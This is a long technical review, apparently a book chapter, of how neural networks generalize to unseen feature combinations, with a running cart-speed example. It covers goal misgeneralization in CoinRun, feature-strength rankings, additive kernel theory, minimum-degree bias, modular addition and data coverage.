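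When just 2% of training levels had a randomly placed coin, agents went for the coin much more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread evenly over the last 20% of each level could find them anywhere. Varying the location worked less well in a maze where the agent had to find a piece of cheese. The agent kept relying on the cheese's usual location in the upper right corner until the region where the cheese could appear was quite large.

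Copying is a less plausible explanation for CoinRun than for the videos. The test levels had new layouts, so the agent couldn't replay a familiar run. It had learned a general way to get past obstacles and a direction to go in. A defender of copying could reply that each short stretch of a level resembles one from training, where the trained response was always to move right.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) traces part of the problem to the training objective. Standard training maximizes the average reward, so a few levels in which the coin is elsewhere barely affect the score. Regret is the difference between the best possible reward in a level and the reward the agent gets. An agent that always runs right has high regret in levels where the coin is out of its way, however rare those levels are. The paper proves that goal misgeneralization can occur when training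 approximately maximizes the average reward, but not when it approximately minimizes the worst-case expected regret. In simple grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust than standard training, although they didn't always find a policy that minimizes worst-case regret. These methods also depend on generating levels that expose the misgeneralization.

### Predicting which feature wins

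In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to predict an agent's preferences from its training history. Their agents learned to reach a coloured shape in a maze, such as a red cross. Some then trained again with a different target. Brown and Young then tested each agent 100 times on each of 276 pairs of objects and recorded which object it reached first, if any.

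The agents' preferences were surprisingly orderly. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, much like a chess rating, and these scores predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the clear-cut pairs they had set aside. Shape generally mattered more than colour, and black, the colour of the maze walls, mattered least. Agents still valued features of their first target after learning to pursue a second. If the two targets shared a feature, the agent came to value it more and learned less about the new feature.

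Brown and Young's predictive model represents each agent with ten adjustable numbers and simulates how training would change them. An object's value is a sum over its features, and training on one target raises the value of other objects according to their similarity to it. In the similarity measure, which they fitted to the agents' choices, the cross has a strength of 8.9, red 4.5 and the diamond 3.5. These strengths match two of the agents well. The one trained on a red cross preferred crosses to red objects, while the one trained on a red diamond preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds. Even within this one maze, whether shape outweighs colour therefore depends on the shape.

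The model predicted the direction of about 88% of clear-cut preferences across 298 agents. This figure accounts for how often agents reached neither object, and it falls to 79% when only the choice between the two objects counts. A version that used only the last round of training did worse on both measures, at 77% and 72% respectively. When fitted only to agents with one round of training, the model also predicted the choices of agents with two rounds much better than chance. Brown and Young used one network design and one training run per agent, so the exact figures may not hold more widely.

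For text, researchers have developed a similar measure, called feature strength. They fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, to sort passages into two groups that differed in two ways at once, such as Spanish code and English prose. Then they tested it on Spanish prose and English code to see whether it sorted by language or by type of text. It sorted by language. They repeated this for 663 pairs drawn from 37 features and gave each feature A a number s(A), chosen so that

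preference for A over B ≈ s(A) − s(B)

The preference is the average log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio between the two labels' probabilities) in favour of A's label on the two unseen combinations. The difference between two features' strengths, estimated from the other pairs, predicted the winner of a left-out pair 92.4% of the time. Features that mark the whole text, such as its language or the use of digits in place of letters, were among the strongest. Lying, harmfulness and flattery were among the weakest, which is worrying for anyone who trains a classifier to detect them.

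The researchers also filled a third cell of the grid, as in the cart example, and labelled it by the weaker feature. The model then labelled the fourth cell by the weaker feature in 69% of cases, but it systematically failed to do so when the difference in strength was more than about 12.7 on the log-odds scale. AI agents carried out most of this work under human direction, and the person in charge thinks at least one of the conclusions is probably wrong, so the details need replication.

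### Whether a ranking carries over to other data

A ranking of features is much less useful if it holds only for the data that produced it. Experiments that compare colour with shape give conflicting results. In Kang and colleagues' videos, colour decided the output until rings replaced the squares. In one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, an agent trained to find a yellow diagonal line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, and it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. In Brown and Young's mazes, shape usually decided the choice. They attribute this to a known bias of convolutional networks, which process images through small local filters. But Langosco and colleagues also used convolutional networks and the same training algorithm, so the type of network can't be the whole explanation. The particular colours and shapes, and how the game draws them, probably matter too.

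Rankings of feature strength carry over better between models than between data sets. The ranking from fine-tuning Qwen3-1.7B correlated at 0.82 to 0.92 with the rankings for four other language models, including one about 19 times larger. In a comparison of 89 image models, biases towards irrelevant features were highly correlated, which suggests that the training data matter more than the training method.

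Even with the same model and the same two features, which feature decides the output can depend on how the training data pair them. The language model learned to sort passages by mood when confident, happy passages formed one group and hesitant, sad ones the other, but it learned to sort by confidence when the researchers paired confidence with sadness instead. Giving each feature a single strength score can't explain that reversal. It was an exception among the pairs they tested, and they couldn't find the cause. When two features had nearly equal strength, about 40% of the fine-tuning runs produced a model that gave the same label to almost every passage and used neither feature.

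## The view that models add up what they learned about the parts

A load slows the cart by 4 km/h on a dry floor, and a wet floor slows the empty cart by 5 km/h. A controller that adds up these effects subtracts both from 10 km/h, the speed of the empty cart on a dry floor, and drives the loaded cart at 1 km/h on a wet floor. This additive prediction equals the sum of the speeds in the two nearest familiar cases minus the speed in the third: 6 + 5 − 10 = 1. No average of the trained speeds can give 1 km/h, because all three are higher.

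An additive model needs very little information. A grid with nine values of one feature and nine of another has 81 cells, but the model only needs a number for each row and each column. For the 40 attributes of the CelebA photographs, one starting value and 40 effects would cover more than a trillion combinations. Adding also makes the cart more cautious when it meets two hazards than when it meets one, which a blend cannot do. But the sum can fall outside sensible limits. If the trained speeds had been 10, 5 and 4 km/h, the additive answer would be −1 km/h, which would make the cart reverse.

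### Why comparing inputs can amount to adding

The linear cart model that illustrated Domingos's theorem compared the new input with every familiar case and still predicted 1 km/h. Lippl and Stachenfeld prove in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?* (2024) that a much larger class of kernel machines must add up what they learned about the parts in a similar way.

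Lippl and Stachenfeld call a representation "compositionally structured" if the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many feature values they share. The simplest example gives every feature value its own on–off indicator, so the wet, loaded cart switches on "wet" and "loaded". The definition deliberately excludes resemblances between particular values, such as damp being closer to wet than to dry, because a model could otherwise generalize from those resemblances rather than from how the features combine. They also show that a compositionally structured representation remains so after passing through an infinitely wide network with random weights. Their theory therefore covers nonlinear models that can fit any training data, including data with many interactions between features.

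The proof regroups the terms of the kernel machine's sum, each a coefficient times a similarity. With two features, each similarity consists of up to four pieces: one that any two inputs have in common, one for sharing the floor, one for sharing the load, and an extra piece for sharing both. Collecting the pieces of each kind gives

output = b + f₁(floor) + f₂(load) + f₁₂(floor, load)

where f₁ adds up the coefficients of all familiar cases with the same floor, f₂ does this for the load, and f₁₂ for cases that match in both. In training, f₁₂ lets the model fit whatever the first three terms miss. But no familiar case matches an unseen combination in both features, so for the blank cell f₁₂ is a sum with nothing in it, and only b + f₁ + f₂ remains.

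With three or more features, the model also has a term for each partial combination that occurred in training. If the cart has driven wet and loaded only by day, the model can still use the term for "wet and loaded" at night. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this "conjunction-wise additivity".

The theorem allows any answer for the cart's single blank cell, since any speed is the sum of two numbers. It constrains the answers once several cells are blank. If two kinds of floor and two kinds of load make four unseen combinations, for example, the two answers on one diagonal of the two-by-two grid must have the same sum as the two on the other, whatever the model learned.

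### How partial memorizing disguises a sum

The theorem allows f₁ and f₂ to differ from the effects a person would read off the grid. We can see how far they can differ by adding a third kind of indicator to the cart example, one for each exact pair of values. For the wet, empty cart, the indicators "wet", "empty" and "wet and empty" are now active, all with equal weight. Two inputs that share one value share one of their three active indicators, so their similarity is 1/3.

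Measure the speeds from their mean of 7, so that the targets are +3, −1 and −2. Many settings of the weights fit these, and gradient descent starting from zero ends at the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. The fit, rounded to two decimals, divides up like this:

| Case | Floor | Load | Exact pair | Total | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, empty | +0.81 | +0.48 | +1.71 | +3.00 | 10 km/h |
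| Dry, loaded | +0.81 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −1.00 | 6 km/h |
| Wet, empty | −1.24 | +0.48 | −1.24 | −2.00 | 5 km/h |
| Wet, loaded | −1.24 | −0.90 | none | −2.14 | 4.9 km/h |

The indicator for "wet and empty" accounts for more than half of the slowdown in that case, and its contribution doesn't carry over to the wet, loaded cart. The same answer also follows directly from the familiar cases. Their weights are −2/7 for dry and empty and 3/7 for each of the other two, so the speed is 7 − 6/7 − 3/7 − 6/7 = 34/7, or about 4.9 km/h.

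A model can learn the right rule and still store part of each training case as a whole, which distorts its answers to new combinations. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a "memorization leak". The preference for small weights causes it. A single indicator needs a weight of 1 to produce an output of 1, and the square of that weight is 1. Three indicators with weights of 1/3 produce the same output, but their squared weights add up to only 1/3. So if there is an indicator for the exact pair, the model will normally put some weight on it.

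How much the leak matters for the cart depends on how strongly the representation encodes exact pairs:

| Share of the similarity due to the exact pair | Answer for the wet, loaded cart |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 km/h |
| 1/3 | 4.9 km/h |
| 1/2 | 5.7 km/h |
| 1 | 7 km/h |

In the top row, inputs that share one value have similarity 1/2, as in the simple distance measure from the first section. Averaging with these similarities gives 5.5 km/h, while fitting a kernel machine with them gives 1 km/h. In the bottom row, the model is a look-up table and returns its baseline. Between these rows, an additive learner that memorizes a little can drive at 5.7 km/h. That is well within the range of speeds that blending gives, so a single speed is not enough to tell whether a model is adding or blending. If the baseline were zero instead of the mean, the model would lean towards zero and answer about 1.9 km/h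 in the second row.

A larger task shows how complete the disguise can be. In "symbolic addition", the first of three tasks that Lippl and Stachenfeld study, each of two features has nine values with hidden numbers from −4 to 4, and the model must output their sum. Training covers only certain rows and columns of the grid. Let p be the number of values whose row and column are in training, and let S be the share of the similarity due to a single feature (1/3 in the worked cart example). If the numbers average zero both overall and among those p values, then the answer to every new pair is

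m × (correct sum), with m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S)

When S is 1/2, there is no leak and m is 1. If the training data contain only the row and column for zero and S is 0.4, m is 2/3, so the model answers about 4.7 for 3 + 4.

When S is 1/3, m is exactly 1/2, and a learner that simply averages the familiar cases sharing a value with the new one gives the same answers. For 3 + 4, those cases are 3 + 0 and 0 + 4, and their average is 3.5, half the correct sum. The two learners agree on all 64 new cells, and their answers always stay within the trained range of −4 to 4. Their answers differ when training includes more rows and columns. Averaging still gives half the correct sum, while m rises to 2/3 with two rows and two columns and to 4/5 with four of each.

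According to the formula, it makes no difference whether the new pairs lie between the trained rows or beyond them. Depth matters, because deeper random networks eventually encode exact pairs more strongly. Lippl and Stachenfeld show that in the limit of infinite depth, ReLU networks encode only exact pairs, so the model becomes a look-up table.

*A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization* (2026) finds that models with "almost additive" representations can memorize exceptions to a rule without harming generalization, but only when training doesn't explicitly penalize large weights.

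### A shortcut, and a task that no sum can solve

In the second task, context dependence, a context feature determines which of two other features sets the category. Each of those two has six values, three for category 1 and three for category 2. The first sets the category in context 1, and the second sets it in context 2. In the hardest version, the training set excludes every input in which the first indicates category 2 and the second indicates category 1.

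A sum can solve this task because each context has occurred with each value of each feature. When the context is 1, the model can use the term for "context 1 and this value of the first feature", and when the context is 2, it can use the corresponding term for the second feature. But the gap in the training data also creates a shortcut. Of the 27 remaining feature pairs, 18 go with category 1 in context 1, and 18 go with category 2 in context 2. A model can therefore get two-thirds of its training data right from the context alone and memorize the rest, but this strategy gets every held-out input wrong.

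The kernel models scored either 100% or 0%. On the hardest version, they succeeded only if their representation encoded pairs of features strongly relative to single features. In an easier version with a smaller gap, the context predicted only 9/16 of the training data, and a much wider range of representations succeeded. Lippl and Stachenfeld call the failure a "shortcut bias". As in the coin experiments, one feature ends up determining the output, but here the cause is a correlation created by the gap in the training data.

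They find the same bias in the cart example's layout of three filled cells and one blank. Suppose the model must label dry floors "fast" and wet floors "slow", whatever the load. If it has seen only an empty cart on each floor, and its representation includes exact pairs as above, it labels the wet, loaded cart "slow" with half the strength of its training answers. Adding a dry, loaded cart to the training examples reduces this to 2/7, because that example, though correctly labeled, associates a load with "fast".

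No sum can solve the third task, transitive equivalence. Six items belong to two hidden groups, say A, B, C and D, E, F. The model learns from some pairs whether the items belong together, and should infer the rest (if A goes with B and B with C, then A goes with C). Let a positive output mean "same group", and suppose the pairs AC, DF, AF and DC are all unseen. For an additive model,

f(A, C) + f(D, F) = f(A, F) + f(D, C)

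The left side must be positive because both of its pairs belong together, and the right side must be negative because neither of its pairs does. So the model gets at least one of the four answers wrong, even though it can fit every training pair perfectly.

An additive model can learn an order, although this looks like a similar problem. If A ranks above B and B above C, the model can give each item a rank and subtract one rank from the other to work out that A is above C. The difference is a sum of two separate contributions, one from each item.

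### Tests on image networks

Lippl and Stachenfeld then tested whether ordinary networks, in which every layer is trained rather than only the output layer, make the same mistakes. They trained convolutional networks on MNIST (handwritten digits), and residual networks and Vision Transformers on CIFAR-10 (small photographs). Residual networks are convolutional networks with connections that skip layers, and Vision Transformers process an image as a sequence of patches. For symbolic addition, each input combined two images, and each class of image stood for a hidden number. They repeated the experiments ten times with random assignments of classes, so that a chance resemblance between two classes would not drive the results. The convolutional networks had 20,000 training samples and the other two kinds had 40,000.

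The networks' average answers to new pairs rose in a nearly straight line with the correct sums but were too small, as the memorization leak predicts. The line was somewhat noisier for residual networks and Vision Transformers. The theory also predicts that a network does better when it encodes exact pairs less strongly. In the convolutional networks, moving the two digits further apart weakened that encoding and brought the answers closer to the correct sums. Residual networks and Vision Transformers also improved with distance, though the effect was much subtler for Vision Transformers. Training on more rows and columns helped as well. These results favour a sum over the simplest blend, which would stay at half the correct answer.

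For context dependence, the convolutional networks had 30,000 training samples and the other two kinds of model again had 40,000. All three kinds did better than chance on the easier versions and worse than chance on the hardest one. Models that failed to learn the task would score about 50%, so the lower scores suggest that the models used the shortcut.

Lippl and Stachenfeld also measured how well a sum describes the networks' answers by fitting a value for each part and each partial combination seen in training. For the convolutional networks on context dependence, the fit generally had an R² above 0.95, though it was worse when the digits were close together. However, a sum can solve these tasks, so a network that got the answers right would also have scored well, and the networks' specific errors are better evidence that they add.

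The theory's numerical predictions were less accurate. The theory assumes a fixed similarity function, but the convolutional networks' function changed substantially during training, and the size of their errors didn't match the formula. Contrary to the formula, fully connected ReLU networks solved symbolic addition perfectly when the new pairs lay between the trained rows but not when the pairs lay beyond those rows.

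Lippl and Stachenfeld also tested 1,800 existing models designed to represent features such as position and shape separately. The answers read out from these models were largely additive when averaged over many tasks. But the models were only partly compositionally structured, and those that encoded exact pairs less strongly did not do better.

### The lowest-degree function that fits

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, reach the additive answer without starting from similarity. Their inputs are strings of bits, each +1 or −1. They withhold one region of the inputs from training and let the model learn the rest almost perfectly, so its answers in the withheld region depend on its inductive bias. Every function of such bits can be written as a sum of products of bits, each with its own coefficient. The function's degree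 is the largest number of bits multiplied together in any one product. An additive function has degree 1, and an interaction between two features adds a product of degree 2.

Take the target x₀x₁ and withhold the inputs where both bits are −1:

| x₀ | x₁ | x₀x₁ | x₀ + x₁ − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 (withheld) | +1 | −3 |

Both functions fit the training data perfectly, but the one on the right has the lower degree. For the withheld row, the right-hand function uses the same calculation as the additive cart, (−1) + (−1) − 1 = −3, and the result is again outside the trained range.

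More precisely, Abbe and colleagues define the minimum-degree interpolator as the function that fits the training data exactly while putting as little weight as possible on the products of highest degree, then on those of the next degree, and so on. Exactly one function meets this description for any given training data. It needn't be additive, because it keeps whatever interactions the data require. In one example, the target is the majority vote of three voters, and voters 1 and 2 never both vote no in training. The minimum-degree function is then

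(x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃) / 2

which still contains two interactions. If the first two voters now vote no and the third votes yes, it gives +1, a yes, although the majority voted no.

Abbe and colleagues prove that training finds such functions in a few simple models. One is the random features model, which computes many fixed, random nonlinear functions of the input and learns only how to weight them. With d input bits, a product of k bits has a squared coefficient of only order 1/dᵏ in these random functions, so the model needs large weights to produce high-degree products. Gradient descent from zero finds the fit with the smallest weights, so it favors low-degree products. The proof applies when the target depends on only a few of very many bits and the nonlinear function meets certain conditions. The preference is weaker with ReLU, for instance. They also prove, more narrowly, that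 two kinds of linear network learn to ignore a bit that never changes in training.

In experiments with 15 bits, a random features model and an encoder-only transformer (a type in which every position can use information from every other) both learned almost exactly the minimum-degree function. A transformer that answers close to −3 when given two −1 bits cannot be averaging the outputs it was trained on, since those were all +1 or −1.

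Two other designs learned what Abbe and colleagues call a "leaky" version. These were an ordinary network with four hidden layers and a two-layer mean-field network, which averages the outputs of a very large number of units. For the x₀x₁ example, every function that fits the data has the form

(1 − α)(x₀ + x₁ − 1) + α·x₀x₁

where α is the leak. The answer in the withheld row is −3 + 4α. For the four-layer network, higher learning rates (larger steps in training) increased the leak, but it stayed below 0.5 at every rate the researchers tried. The answer therefore stayed below −1, the lowest trained output, and averaging cannot explain this network either.

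The attention pattern also matters. In a causal transformer, the type behind most text generators, each position can use only itself and earlier positions. Abbe and colleagues trained causal transformers to compute the product of two of 16 bits, with one of the two always +1 in training. When the networks lacked explicit information about position, the leak was 0.55 and 0.47 in two of the eight arrangements tested, and 0.15 or less in the others. With position information restored, the largest leak was 0.17.

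Abbe and colleagues also respond to a finding by Zhou and colleagues (2024), whose transformers did not learn the minimum-degree function for a logical AND. Zhou and colleagues conjecture that transformers learn the shortest program in a language for describing what transformers can easily compute. Abbe and colleagues reply that the experiment is a boundary case because every bit affected the target. They tested a transformer on a product of four bits, with one bit fixed in training. It almost recovered the true product when there were no irrelevant bits, but learned the minimum-degree function when a few were added. Real inputs usually contain many irrelevant details, which supports their reply, but the test also shows that the bias toward minimum-degree functions isn't inherent to transformers.

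Newer work looks for the cause in transformers themselves. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) argues that functions of higher degree require larger weights and put the network in a more sharply curved region of the loss, where small changes to the parameters raise the loss more. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that randomly initialized transformers favour functions whose output rarely changes when a single bit flips. Its theory also predicts that transformers effectively cannot learn certain functions, including one called FIRST, yet they learn FIRST at practical input lengths. So a bias at the start of training doesn't always determine what a network learns. *Making Transformers Logical* (2026) reuses several of the Boolean tasks to test whether transformers follow the minimum-degree bias or keep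 the target's interactions.

### When features have more than two values

With more than two values per feature, the bias towards low degree is less reliable. *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen* (Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe, 2024) considers a model that must learn to multiply two numbers but is trained only on examples in which at least one of them is 1. The function x₁ + x₂ − 1 fits all of these examples and has the lowest degree, but it would give 6 for 3 × 4.

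Pushkin and colleagues prove that random features models learn the minimum-degree function for any real-valued inputs if the random weights are small enough. With weights of the usual size, they can fail to do so even on a trivial task. In one example, the correct output is always 1, and the first feature, x₁, is also always 1 in training. The minimum-degree function is the constant 1, but a model with the nonlinear function (1 + x)² learns (2/5)x₁ + 3/5 instead. Because this function depends on x₁, which never varied in training, the output drops to 1/5 if x₁ changes to −1. In their experiments with transformers, some learned the minimum-degree function and others learned one of higher degree.

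### Interactions and learned representations

Even where the bias holds, the lowest-degree function may be wrong. The additive answer of 1 km/h is close if the safe speed for a wet, loaded cart is 2 km/h, but it is far too slow if the safe speed is 6 km/h, and a blend does better. Multiplication and "exactly one of the two" have strong interactions, so an additive model gets them wrong however much data it has on the separate parts.

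Abbe and colleagues regard the minimum-degree bias as a form of Occam's razor that may not suit reasoning tasks, and they tried to correct it. Their target function arranged the bits in a circle and summed the products of each three neighbours. They withheld the inputs in which three particular neighbours were all −1. Rotating the circle leaves the target unchanged but changes the minimum-degree function. They added a penalty to the training loss whenever reordering the bits changed the transformer's output, and the mean squared error over all inputs fell from 8.14 to 0.95. The minimum-degree function would have an error of 8, so the transformer trained without the penalty had learned almost exactly that function. Choosing this penalty required knowing in advance that the order of the bits mattered little to the target.

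Lippl and Stachenfeld show that a network can also avoid being additive by changing its internal representation during training. They trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer on transitive equivalence, the task that no additive model can solve. Networks with large initial weights barely changed their representation and failed on the new pairs, as the theorem implies. The representation changed a great deal when the initial weights were very small, and those networks answered the new pairs correctly.

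The explanation again involves small weights, but this time they help. A network that can reshape its hidden units keeps its total weight down by reusing one unit for several overlapping pairs, such as AB, BC and AC. Lippl and Stachenfeld inspected the trained network and found that each unit had identical weights for all items in the same group. Such a unit responds identically to A and C, so the network treats the unseen pair AC like one it has already learned.

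On an MNIST version of the task, a convolutional network failed completely when the two digits lay on top of each other and improved as they moved apart. The same networks still added up what they had learned about the parts on symbolic addition and context dependence, two tasks that such a sum can solve.

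## The view that models learn a rule that covers new combinations

In the last of Lippl and Stachenfeld's experiments, a network that reshaped its internal representation solved a task that no sum of separate contributions can handle. This suggests a more optimistic view, that a network may learn how its features combine and apply that rule to any combination, familiar or not. Blending, shortcuts and plain sums would then result from training data that cover too few combinations, rather than from how networks work, and should become less common as the data cover more.

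Modular addition, the task on which Hu and colleagues studied late generalization, is the classic example. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer to add pairs of numbers modulo 113, using a random 30% or so of all pairs. In 2023, they worked out how it came to solve the pairs it hadn't trained on.

The network had learned to place the numbers around a circle and add their angles. On a clock face with 12 hours, for example, 9 lies at 270 degrees and 5 at 150 degrees. The angles add up to 420 degrees, which is the same position as 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock, and 9 + 5 is indeed 2 in this arithmetic. The network represents each number by the cosine and sine of its angle and combines two numbers with the school identity

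cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

and its counterpart for the sine. It then scores every candidate answer by how close its angle is to α + β. It does this on several circles at once, with the numbers spaced differently around each, so that the correct answer clearly gets the highest total score.

This method covers new pairs because the angle for 47 is the same whatever the other number is. With 30% of the pairs in training, 47 is the first number in about 34 of them, which is plenty for learning its angle. The method multiplies a quantity from one number by a quantity from the other, so it isn't additive.

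But a random sample leaves nearly every missing pair surrounded by trained ones. When Hu and colleagues instead removed a square block of pairs, their networks still got some of its pairs wrong after the late improvement. An exact algorithm would have solved the whole block, so what a network learns depends on which pairs are missing as well as how many.

For the cart, a rule of this kind might be that a load multiplies the speed by 0.6 and a wet floor multiplies it by 0.5. The wet, loaded cart then drives at

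10 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 3 km/h

which is slower than any trained speed but faster than the additive answer of 1 km/h. The trouble is that the three familiar speeds fit the sum and the product equally well. Suppose the engineer adds a damp floor, on which the empty cart drives at 8 km/h. If the loaded cart drives at 4.8 km/h there, the product fits and the sum doesn't. If it drives at 4 km/h, it is the other way round. One filled cell elsewhere in the grid can therefore tell the learner something about the blank one, provided that the same rule holds on every floor.

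### When recombination must work

Wiedemer and colleagues, whose image-drawing networks appeared in the first section, proved a theorem about when a perfect fit to the training data guarantees correct answers on every new combination. They assume that the output arises in two steps. A separate function for each component produces an intermediate result, and a composition function C puts the results together:

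f(z₁, z₂) = C(φ₁(z₁), φ₂(z₂))

In their images, φ₁ and φ₂ each draw one simple shape, and C lays one drawing over the other. The theorem has three main conditions, besides technical ones such as smooth functions. The model must use the same C as the process that produced the data. Every value of each component must occur in training. Each value must also occur with enough different values of the other components to reveal its full contribution, a condition Wiedemer and colleagues call "sufficient support".

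The proof reconstructs the component functions φ₁ and φ₂. When one component changes slightly, the change in the output depends on how much the component's drawing changed and how sensitive C is to that change. The change in the output can be measured from the training data, and C is known, so one can solve for the change in the drawing. Adding up these changes from a known starting point recovers each function in full. C then gives the output for any pair.

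Sufficient support matters because components can hide each other. If the front shape always covers the same part of the back shape, no training image shows what is underneath. The same can happen with the cart if the true rule is to obey the lower of two limits, one set by the floor and one by the load. If the wet floor's limit is 5 km/h and the load's is 6 km/h, an engineer who tests the load only on a wet floor would always see 5 km/h and never discover the load's limit.

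The experiments varied the training images and the network. They used either the ordinary network or the "two-part" network, which draws each shape separately. The two networks had about the same number of parameters.

| Training images | Network | R² on familiar kinds of image | R² over all combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random combinations | Ordinary | 0.931 | 0.931 |
| One shape varies at a time | Ordinary | 0.948 | −0.500 |
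| One shape varies at a time | Two-part | 0.957 | 0.951 |
| Both vary, but stay fairly similar | Two-part | 0.954 | 0.945 |
| Both vary, but stay very similar | Two-part | 0.867 | 0.589 |

The first two rows are good evidence for the thin-data view. The ordinary network can represent all the combinations, and it does so when the training images include a random sample of them. It fails only when the sample contains just one row and one column of the grid. The last row shows that a suitable architecture doesn't remove the need for coverage. Its training images often hid part of the back shape, and its results varied widely between runs.

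Wiedemer and colleagues stress that their conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In one run, they changed how the network layered its drawings, so that no training set could meet the support condition. The network still scored 0.979 over all combinations.

The first condition is the most demanding, because somebody has to know C. The three familiar speeds give an answer of 3 km/h if the cart's designer builds in multiplication, but 1 km/h if the designer mistakenly builds in addition, and nothing in the familiar data would reveal the mistake. Wiedemer and colleagues think C is approximately known in many cases, such as objects in a scene or instruments in a piece of music, but has to be learned for language.

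### How coverage decides the outcome

A network can learn to treat features separately without being designed to, if the data make it hard to do anything else. In *Data Distributional Properties As Inductive Bias for Systematic Generalization*, del Río, Raymond-Sáez and colleagues (2025) tested this with computer-generated scenes of spheres, cubes and cylinders. A transformer received an image and a partial text description, and had to fill in missing properties such as an object's shape. The researchers left certain combinations of colour and shape, involving cubes and cylinders, out of the 75,000 training examples, then tested the model on those combinations.

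With eight colours, the model named shapes almost perfectly on familiar pairings and was wrong nearly every time on new ones. A model that had simply failed to learn about shape would have been right a third of the time by guessing, so this one was evidently using colour to decide the shape, as in the single-feature view. More training examples of the same kind made the result slightly worse.

When the researchers raised the number of colours to 216, accuracy on the new pairings rose by 89 percentage points (86 in one figure caption). A model trained on only a quarter of the examples, but with 216 colours, also did far better than the eight-colour model trained on all of them. Their explanation is that a model can memorize which shapes go with eight colours, but with 216 it becomes easier to recognize shape by itself. Shrinking the eight-colour model made it worse on new pairings and enlarging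 the 216-colour model made it better, so the extra colours don't seem to help by using up the model's capacity.

They also varied how much an object's colour revealed about its shape while keeping the number of colours fixed. The model did better on new pairings when colour revealed less about shape (a correlation of −0.79). But more colours still helped when colour revealed a similar amount about shape, so diversity does more than weaken the link between the two features.

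Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, reach much the same conclusion from experiments that vary the amount of data, the number of concepts and the coverage of combinations. They find that success on new combinations comes from more diverse data, not just more data. With broader coverage, their models learned to represent an input as a sum of separate parts, one for each concept. They also prove that a model with this structure can generalize perfectly from few combinations. The rule view and the additive view overlap here, because the representation is a sum even when the final answer isn't. Two widely used pretrained image models, DINO and CLIP, did better than chance on new combinations but were far from perfect.

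In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025), a simulated robot handled new commands much better when it had a larger vocabulary and more training examples. Each command combined a verb, an adjective and a noun, and the robot always trained on a third of the possible commands. With 6 verbs, 6 adjectives and 5 nouns, it trained on 60 commands and succeeded on 85.1% of the 120 left out. With 4, 4 and 3, it trained on 16 and succeeded on 29% of the 32 left out. It did equally well on trained commands in both cases. Because vocabulary and the number of training examples increased together, the experiment can't separate their effects.

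Gangloff and Hůla provide the clearest test of which combinations matter, using Sudoku-like puzzles that add two to four extra rules to a fixed base. Each extra rule has up to four parts: a type, an axis, a position and a number. For example, one rule makes each cell in row 6 three higher than the cell in the same column of row 1, wrapping around after 6. The model received either a short symbolic description of the current rules, two solved puzzles to infer them from, or no information about them. The table gives the percentage of puzzles it solved completely.

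| Test puzzles | No information | Description | Two solved examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| New set of rules, drawn from a varied training set | 65.4 | 98.5 | 95.4 |
| New pairs of rules | 63.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 |
| New rule, "supported" | 56.7 | 79.0 | 90.8 |
| New rule, "unsupported" | 52.1 | 34.6 | 65.0 |

A new rule is supported if every two of its parts occurred together in some training rule, and unsupported otherwise. In the bottom row, the training rules included links between rows and rules about columns, but no links between columns. Giving the model an accurate description of such a rule made its results worse on balance.

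Gangloff and Hůla kept these test puzzles fixed and gradually added training puzzles with other column links. Accuracy with the description rose from 34.6% to 79.0%. In a similar test with new pairs of rules, descriptions gave higher accuracy than solved examples once about a fifth of the training worlds (sets of rules) mixed the two groups.

Accuracy on unsupported rules also rose without any new combinations, reaching 58.8% when the researchers blanked out the description for half of the training samples. They suggest that a model that always receives a correct description never learns to work out rules from the grid, so it has nothing else to use when the description contains an unfamiliar pairing. These results all come from one small network design with about a million parameters, and the researchers did not test language models.

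These measures of coverage are still fairly new. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) proposes a continuous scale, from an even sample of combinations to extreme gaps, because earlier work on transformers mostly tested the extremes. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (2025) instead defines coverage by what a model could achieve through substitution. For example, if 2 + 3 and 1 + 4 have led to the same results in several longer sums, a model can swap one for the other in a new sum. An input is covered if a model could handle it through such swaps, whatever the model's architecture. Success on any other input needs a different mechanism, so it would be much better evidence of a general rule than success on covered inputs, which could come from substitution alone.

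### What counts as evidence of an interaction

No learner can infer an interaction for which it has no evidence. It may still be right by chance, as the cart's controller would be if the interaction term c happened to start at the right value. To do better than chance, it needs information from the data or from its design, though that information can be surprisingly indirect.

Šola, Shen and Bühlmann (2026), in *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions*, look for such information in random variation. They consider data in which only one feature is active at a time, as when a laboratory tests every drug by itself and wants to predict the effect of two together. The cart's three familiar cases have this form. In the simplest version of their model, the outcome is

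Y = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + g(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + h(ε))

where f₁ and f₂ are separate effects, g is a curved function that creates the interaction, and ε is random noise. The noise enters inside g, together with the features, and this makes the method possible.

Suppose the engineer records several runs in each situation. The empty cart's speed varies between 9 and 11 km/h on a dry floor, and between 4.5 and 5.5 km/h on a wet one. The variation shrinks in proportion to the speed, so whatever causes it (worn wheels, say) seems to multiply with the effect of the floor. If a load acts in the same way, its effect will multiply too, and the engineer can fill in the blank cell with 3 km/h even though no run put a loaded cart on a wet floor.

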